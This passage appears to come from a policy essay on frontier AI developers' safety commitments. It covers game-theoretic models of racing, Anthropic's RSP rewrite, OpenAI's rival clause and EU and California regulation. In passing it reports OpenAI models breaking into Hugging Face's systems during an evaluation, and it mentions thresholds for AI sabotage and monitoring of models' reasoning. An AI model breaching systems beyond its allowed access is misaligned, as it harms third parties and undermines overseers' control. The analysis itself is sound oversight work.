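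Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give reasons to expect a small *s*. An AI disaster would mostly harm people other than the company and its customers, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. One with $20 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage would bear at most 2% of it. This share shrinks as the disaster grows, so companies have the weakest private incentive to prevent the worst disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups take even less care over extreme risks because they are struggling to survive.

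*R* depends on what other people can see. Users notice when a model refuses a biology question, but they cannot tell whether a second employee must approve access to the model weights. A company therefore gains more trust from visible precautions than from hidden ones. Anthropic treats trust as an asset. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists its chief executive's reputation among the risks to its business. Investors may value precaution less than customers do. Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

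Companies have motives besides profit, and Askell and colleagues treat a purely profit-driven company as a worst case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special share, so their beliefs about the danger may matter more than founders' beliefs do at most public companies.

### Adding a rival

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to keep safeguards costing $50 million (all figures here are invented). Each company's safeguards are worth $30 million to itself and $30 million to its rival, because a disaster at either one would damage the whole industry. If only one company drops its safeguards, it also takes $20 million of business from the other. The table shows the resulting gains in millions of dollars, compared with a market where neither has safeguards. Each cell lists the company's gain first and its rival's second.

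| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps safeguards** | 10, 10 | −40, 50 |
| **Company drops safeguards** | 50, −40 | 0, 0 |

If the rival keeps its safeguards, the company gains $10 million by keeping its own and $50 million by dropping them. If the rival drops them, the company loses $40 million by keeping its own and nothing by dropping them. Dropping them is better in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their safeguards and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the formula, the left side is $30 million, and the threat of losing business has raised the cost from $50 million to $70 million.

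Now suppose that a company that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them also loses $60 million through lawsuits and departing customers. Courts and customers can blame it because the rival has shown that the safeguards were practical. If both companies drop them, nobody can make that comparison, and neither loses the $60 million.

| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
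| **Company keeps safeguards** | 10, 10 | −40, −10 |
| **Company drops safeguards** | −10, −40 | 0, 0 |

Each company now does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other. If a company believes its rival will keep the safeguards with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* − 40(1 − *q*) from keeping its own and −10*q* from dropping them. Keeping them is better when *q* is above two thirds. If neither company could take the other's customers, *q* would only need to be above one third.

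A $60 million fine for dropping safeguards, whatever the rival did, would remove the need for trust. A company that kept its safeguards while its rival dropped them would still lose $40 million, but it would lose $60 million if it dropped them too. Askell and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why drug companies generally do not race to the bottom on safety, although they too profit from being early. Regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for unsafe products.

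### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is structured like the prisoner's dilemma. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it this way: each competitor chooses a level of safety, more safety means slower development, and only one can win. A competitor that cuts safety improves its chances and gives the others a reason to do the same. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) instead divides the market in proportion to speed. With two companies, one that works 50% faster takes 60% of the market (1.5 / 2.5), so even a modest gain in speed can be worth more than safeguards cost.

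Restraint can survive when companies respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed *g*. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β.

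- When the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- When it is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, but restraint is.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would prefer joint restraint, but a leader that slows down briefly against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

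The middle and upper ranges may not apply to biological weapons. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster destroys both firms, whereas a biological attack that killed thousands of people might leave every AI developer in business. If so, the developers' own risk is in the lowest range, even when the risk to the public is high.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of a small *s* from the effect of rivalry. In the paper's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Rivalry for the commercial prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, and most of the rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If racing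 carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, rivalry explains 44% of the difference.

The split suggests that liability alone would leave much of the race in place. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the rivalry so that companies would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but is not evidence that it is that strong. It also leaves out harm to people outside the industry. It does bear directly on unilateral precaution, because when a single company in the model slows to the common limit, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost.

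These models assume that companies make calculated decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they reacted to their opponent's latest choice. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Participants in an experiment are a poor substitute for a company with a board and lawyers, but the result gives some reason to expect the company that is falling behind to loosen its rules first.

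### The record of the chemical industry

The best-studied case of companies regulating themselves is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. It followed an accident that killed thousands at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and a fall in favourable opinion of the industry from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the programme's first years for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

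King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they were slower. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) corrected for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, a gap equal to about four years of the average plant's progress.

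The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year per 100 plants. A different method gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The private-incentive formula may explain this. An accident injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Members therefore bore a larger share of the harm from accidents and had more reason to follow the code on them. Misuse of an AI model is like pollution, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Theft of model weights is closer to an accident, because the company itself loses its most valuable secret.

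Outside certification added little when the association made it compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no discernible effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019), and Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). One reason may be that certifiers had less to enforce beyond what the law already required. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

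Members still benefited from the programme. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that, after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others. Companies in an industry can therefore gain part of *R* together, including members that have changed little.

The American nuclear industry did better. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They note that the industry had few companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete hard, and in 2025 no regulator could shut down a model when its developer broke its own framework. In those respects, the AI companies were closer to the chemical companies.

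### Five ways out of a precaution

When doubt counts against a company and the safeguards become a burden, it can escape the burden in several ways.

| Way out | Cost to the company | What outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests | A large trial, which may confirm the danger | The results, if published |
| Fewer tests | Almost nothing | Gaps in the safety report |
| Redefined threshold | Time spent on drafting | New wording in the policy |
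| Weaker safeguards | Embarrassment if testers find out | Little, unless they test the product |
| New rule for doubtful cases | Open criticism | The change itself |

Better tests are the only way to end the precaution that also reduces the doubt about whether the model is dangerous, but they are often a poor investment. If a trial has a 10% chance of ruling out the danger, and doing so would save the company $50 million, the trial is worth at most $5 million to the company.

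Running fewer tests works only under a rule that counts doubt in the company's favour.

A company can end the obligation by redefining the threshold. It loses almost nothing by doing so, and the change is hard to criticise because vague thresholds do need clearer wording. If it weakens its safeguards instead, it can keep the designation, and with it most of *R*, while cutting *C*. Writing a new rule is the most conspicuous choice, but it settles the matter for all later models at once.

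Any of these changes can be legitimate. Outsiders should be more suspicious when a change loosens a requirement shortly before it would have become expensive to meet, and when the company offers no new evidence about the danger.

### Precaution as advertising or lobbying

Some critics suspect that *R* is the only motive, and that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful or to win regulation that hurts its competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports a similar charge from the head of OpenAI. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called Mythos too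 dangerous to release, and that it put the model on sale two months later with guardrails added.

A company sincerely following an if-then rule would also produce the sequence Marcus describes, so that sequence does little to distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. Altman made his charge as a competitor, and he had himself presented OpenAI's precaution over GPT-5.3-Codex as if the capability were proven.

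The burdens a company accepts are better evidence. A company can advertise with an announcement alone, without employing staff to protect the model's weights or running a filter that drives away biologists. Anthropic accepted both burdens, so publicity is unlikely to be its only motive. A company that wanted only publicity would announce its designations prominently and neglect the parts of the precaution that nobody sees. The eleven months in which Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors look like such neglect, but the company disclosed that lapse itself.

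The accusation about lobbying is harder to settle. A company that already pays for safeguards gains when the law makes its rivals pay too, as the $60 million fine in the example shows. It would want that law whether it sincerely wanted to make precaution affordable or cynically wanted to burden competitors. The two motives would lead to different lobbying mainly on rules that demand more than the company already does, or that exempt smaller rivals.

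A company can profit from a precaution and still be right to take it. If *R* leads a company to adopt safeguards that the public needs, the public benefits whatever the company's motive. The risk is that the company will drop the safeguards once the publicity ends.

### Three predictions

Developers will probably keep precautions that cost little. Anthropic's newest classifiers probably add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. Even a small *R* covers such a cost. The prediction would be wrong if a developer dropped inexpensive screening merely because a competitor had none.

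Companies are likely to weaken expensive precautions over time, and for companies this rich the main cost is delay. Suppose that a new model would earn $100 million a week and that making it safe takes ten weeks. The delay would cost $1 billion. Even if it prevented $5 billion in expected harm, a company bearing 2% of that harm would save only $100 million and would need an *R* above $900 million to justify waiting. Developers are therefore unlikely to hold back a finished model for months over unresolved doubt while a rival sells a comparable one, and a company that has fallen behind is likely to be the least willing to do so. Several long delays of this kind would count against this account of company behavior, or would show that *R* is much larger than it appears.

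Companies will probably loosen the wording of a threshold in the months before it becomes burdensome, and will rarely break their own rules openly. An open breach loses trust at once, while a company that rewrites the rule beforehand can say that it has kept its word. The prediction fails if companies usually leave the wording alone and accept the burden, or tighten the wording as the burden approaches. Anthropic's revisions of 2025 and 2026 helped to suggest this pattern, so they are weaker evidence for it than changes at other developers would be.

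## Checking the record: how the rules changed under competition

Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, nine months after it had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It kept the safeguards it had already built, but withdrew its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back future models until they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 that allowed it to lower its requirements in response to rivals with weaker safeguards. Neither company appears to have lowered the protections that came with its 2025 designations to match a competitor.

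### What Anthropic withdrew

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to take interim measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, and to withdraw the model or delete its weights if those measures were not enough. It had also promised to pause the training of equally capable models until its security met the standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains none of these steps. GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet its remaining commitments.

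Anthropic also removed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Under version 2.2, if a model reached this threshold, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals of their own. It no longer promises such a case, although GovAI notes that its new Risk Reports may include some of the same content. In the same month as the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. This closely fits the prediction that companies loosen a threshold shortly before it becomes burdensome.

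### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
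| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
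| Automated AI research | Security research, logging of development work and alignment assessments | A strong argument covering state-backed users, insiders and the models themselves |

The largest change is in security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required protection against state hackers for models that reached the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, and Anthropic expected to require it for models that could help state weapons programmes. That level of protection is now only a recommendation.

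Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals include keeping central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and misconduct, and proposing regulation that becomes stricter as the risk grows. The goals are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. It can revise them, but says it will try not to lower a goal just because it could not reach it. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, whereas under the old policy an unmet requirement could have stopped a launch.

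The other addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, says whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic must also say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, so readers could learn from the report that it is operating below the standard it considers safe. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way, but it objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

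Later amendments tightened some rules and loosened others. According to the changelog of version 3.4, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power in April to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring its public reports to disclose every redaction, as its previous report had already done. But it also stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Anthropic had presented wide staff access as a check on excessive redaction, so this change weakened that check.

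### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

The ambiguity explains why Anthropic's designations did little to persuade governments and rivals. It does not by itself explain why the company had to abandon its own rule, because the rule for doubtful cases was meant to handle ambiguous results and had done so for Opus 4. The ambiguity is a more serious objection when combined with the strictest requirements, because if doubt alone triggers safeguards that nobody can build, the company must stop for as long as its tests remain weak.

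To show how strict those requirements could be, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that SL5, the highest of its security levels, is "currently not possible". GovAI equates Anthropic's next standard, ASL-4, with SL4, one level lower. RAND's conclusion is relevant because Anthropic had warned that automated AI research might need more than ASL-4, but it does not show that meeting ASL-4 was impossible.

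Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the old rule wherever workable safeguards existed. By its own account, it had acted alone in introducing ASL-3 and had done so "at reasonable costs", so it could not justify dropping the rule for biology on the grounds that it was impossible to follow.

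The political argument is accurate as a description, although California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks. GovAI replied that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

### What became of the rule for doubtful cases

Version 3.0 has no equivalent of Anthropic's earlier promise to treat a model as over a threshold when the company could not show that it was under. Anthropic now promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and if it is unsure, it can say so and continue.

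Some of the old approach remains in the definitions. The sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, but Anthropic commits itself only to reporting at that threshold. Its recommendations for the industry still put the burden of argument on the developer, though Anthropic mostly recommends this burden to others without accepting it unconditionally for itself.

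This currently makes little difference for known biological weapons, because the ASL-3 safeguards are running and Anthropic has promised to maintain them. It matters more where the stronger safeguards do not yet exist, as with automated research in August 2026.

Anthropic may still choose to take precautions when tests cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. Its February announcement described this as the company's practice when models came close to a threshold. While the practice lasts, it can protect the public as well as a promise would, but if Anthropic stops, outsiders cannot accuse it of breaking a rule.

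### Commitments that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The last row of the table shows the situation the appendix leaves open.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
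| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how good they are | No specific commitment to delay |

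The last situation is probably the most common in a close race. Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In April, it clarified in an amendment that it may also pause in other cases, at its own discretion.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to be more careful when in doubt about a model, but under Appendix A, doubt about competitors now releases the company from the duty to delay.

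In the second game in the previous section, a company did better by keeping its safeguards if it thought the probability that its rival would keep them was above two thirds. Suppose that "strong evidence" means 90% confidence. A company that is 80% sure that its rival will keep its safeguards would gain an average of $8 million by keeping its own instead of dropping them, but a commitment worded like Anthropic's would not require it to do so. Two companies with the same clause could both go ahead because neither could prove that the other was careful. Anthropic responds that developers should make their safety measures easy for others to verify.

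Version 3.0 also covers decisions that rest on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then inform the board and the trust.

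The comparison and the extra approval are a useful check on an argument that companies can easily abuse. But Anthropic decides whether the risk is high and whether the argument plays a major role, and neither requirement applies if it rates the risk as low.

Marginal risk is also a weaker excuse for dropping safeguards than it may appear. In the earlier invented example, safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of $10 billion in expected harm, so a 1% chance of danger was enough to justify them. Suppose four in five of the attackers these safeguards stop would switch to a rival's unprotected model. The safeguards would then prevent only 10% of the harm, and the break-even probability would rise to 5%. A developer that put the chance of danger at 20% should still keep them.

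### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI described its own clause when it updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
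- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported this as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The article contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk". That comparison exaggerates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new framework still requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

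If a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent that cut, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition. Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check.

Anthropic had a similar exception before its rewrite. GovAI traces it to the first RSP, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posing a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic then lowered its own safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government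 to act. OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect, because the rival must already have released its system.

OpenAI's framework now has a high standard that the company may lower if a rival is careless. Anthropic guarantees a lower standard and promises to exceed it when it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's approach is stronger as written, provided that its leaders apply the standard strictly.

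OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, and in the summer of 2026 it became more cautious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes stronger security for research systems and wider monitoring of models' reasoning. The company cited the first signs of Astra's hacking ability and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that arose from a model evaluation. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, far more than Anthropic's newest classifiers probably add.

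The framework's text has been slower to change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had therefore become stricter in practice before any new rule required it, and it was still unclear whether the clause on rivals would change.

It is less clear who will apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters because the framework relies so heavily on judgement that a weaker team could reach different results under the same wording.

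### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. His main defence of the new version is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. He argues that staff were under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had could force the company to pause. He also argues that companies know too little about the future to write good binding rules years in advance, and that achievable goals do more to motivate people to work on safety.

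Karnofsky does not think a pause by one company would make others follow. He expects a pause to look like a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is unclear, and he thinks some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right about those rivals, they would continue regardless of what Anthropic did, and more trust would not stop them.

His point about distorted judgement is strong, but the new policy only reduces the pressure, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still trigger an outside review or a delay. His argument about the future is weaker than it seems, since a company can always say it knows too little to bind itself. The case is strongest for requirements that depend on technology nobody has, and weakest for ASL-3, which Anthropic had already put in place.

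GovAI reacted negatively at first, then more favourably. It thought that if Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards in time, the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception, or drop the promise openly. GovAI had never thought a pause was likely, and it preferred the last option partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to describe its marginal risk as small even when it was not.

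But GovAI also saw a loss, because a pause would have signaled danger more credibly than a report in which a company acknowledges high risk while justifying a launch. It suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. OpenAI's pending rewrite will be an early sign of whether that happens.

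In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on and of making future agreements between companies and governments harder. He did credit the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

Much of his evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff had told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic who said the first RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, and quoted the policy's statement that "we commit to pause the scaling". Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy made the limits clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

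Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and its staff had made the early commitments sound far more rigid than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism. He also said staff had been able to follow early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025. Some employees were therefore already discussing a replacement when Anthropic applied its rule for doubtful cases to Opus 4.

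Even some critics thought the old policy was unworkable. Habryka said that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for breaking its word. Jared Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn and said it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

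Anthropic rewrote the policy under its general power to amend it, which the policy had always allowed. The policy also contained an exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic did not invoke it, and wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced ahead with weak safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The company followed its own procedure, but thezvi's charge is still largely fair, because a promise to pause means little if the company can withdraw it before the conditions for a pause arrive. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

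### What has lasted

The companies' conduct up to December 2026 looks better than their promises.

| Precaution | What the companies have done | What they still promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Kept them since May 2025, apart from the lapse on contractor platforms | To maintain or improve them, whatever competitors do |
| OpenAI's High safeguards in biology | Kept them for Astra in September 2026 | To have them before release, unless the clause on rivals applies |
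| Acting on doubt alone | Both did so in biology, and OpenAI also in cybersecurity | Nothing explicit |
| Holding back a model | Anthropic withheld general access to Mythos-class models until June 2026, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release | Anthropic to delay in two of the Appendix A situations, OpenAI until the safeguards are sufficient |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | Anthropic has made research on stronger security a public goal | Anthropic only recommends it to the industry |

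ASL-3 is the clearest case of a precaution that has lasted. Anthropic has kept it for more than 18 months, through a succession of stronger models and a complete rewrite of the policy that introduced it. Anthropic has promised to continue it, but says that the specific measures may change and that it cannot guarantee success against attackers who adapt. ASL-3 has also become cheap to run, so keeping it shows little about how Anthropic would treat an expensive precaution.

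The decision on Mythos is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release, and it delayed general sales of Mythos-class models for about two months. No specific commitment in the weakened RSP required the delay. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and at the biological thresholds Anthropic promises safeguards rather than restricted access.

Two months is a substantial delay in this industry, and it counts somewhat against the prediction that developers will not hold back finished models. But that prediction was about developers who are unsure whether a model is dangerous while a rival sells a comparable one. Anthropic was acting on a stated belief that Mythos was dangerous. It also had fewer customers to lose by waiting if it was ahead of its rivals, and thezvi described it at the beginning of April as arguably in the lead.

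In October 2026, Dario Amodei listed costly measures that Anthropic had taken, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei was not a neutral judge, especially in the month when the company filed its prospectus, so his list is most useful as a set of claims for outsiders to check. Measures from before February 2026 show what Anthropic did under its stricter policy. Any later measures that it adopted at real expense, while competitors did without them, would be much better evidence that Anthropic can stay cautious without the stricter policy's commitments.

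## Making precaution binding: laws, agreements and outside review

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Outside rules can prevent such withdrawals, and by December 2026 the European Union, California and the US federal government each had some power over frontier developers. How well a rule secures precaution depends on whether a developer must treat a model as dangerous when tests cannot rule it out, whether the developer can rewrite the threshold, and what happens if it breaks the rule. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was strong on the first point and weak on the other two.

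### The EU's required safety margin

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

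Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must define tiers for each major risk, based on measurable capabilities, and decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin for weak tests, abilities that emerge after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous can hardly make that judgment, so doubt counts against release, much as it did under Anthropic's 2025 rule.

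The Code gives no figure for the margin, although its size can change whether a model passes. Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 as acceptable in its weapons-planning trial, and Opus 4 scored 2.53. Opus 4 would pass with a 5% margin, which lowers the limit to 2.66, but fail with a 10% margin, which lowers it to 2.52. The developer chooses the margin, but it must suit the risk and reflect the uncertainty of the tests. With so few participants, the true uplift could easily have been 3.5, so a 5% margin would have been hard to defend.

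A developer must also act before going further, for example by restricting or withholding a model, if it can reasonably foresee that the model's risk will soon be unacceptable. Anthropic's November declaration about automated research was based on a forecast, and the company's own policy left the consequences unclear.

Developers write their own tiers and can revise them, but they must justify the tiers, explain each revision in a changelog and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receives the unredacted framework within five business days. Developers must also send it a report on each model, describing the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three developers they studied had said what results would have changed its conclusion.

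The Code also requires developers to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. A company could still narrow that list, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it would have to justify the change to a regulator.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Act lets the Office demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also make a company take a model off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

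For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier invented example, a ten-week delay to make a model safe cost $1 billion. The fine would make that delay worthwhile only if the company thought its chance of being fined was above two thirds. For safeguards that cost $50 million, a chance above 3.3% would be enough.

That chance depends on how well the regulator can find breaches. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

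The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices since. The newsletter describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

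The law also does not yet cover the two decisions that began this practice, on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Both came out before 2 August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance.

### California and New York: a duty to follow one's own framework

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes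 its thresholds and safeguards.

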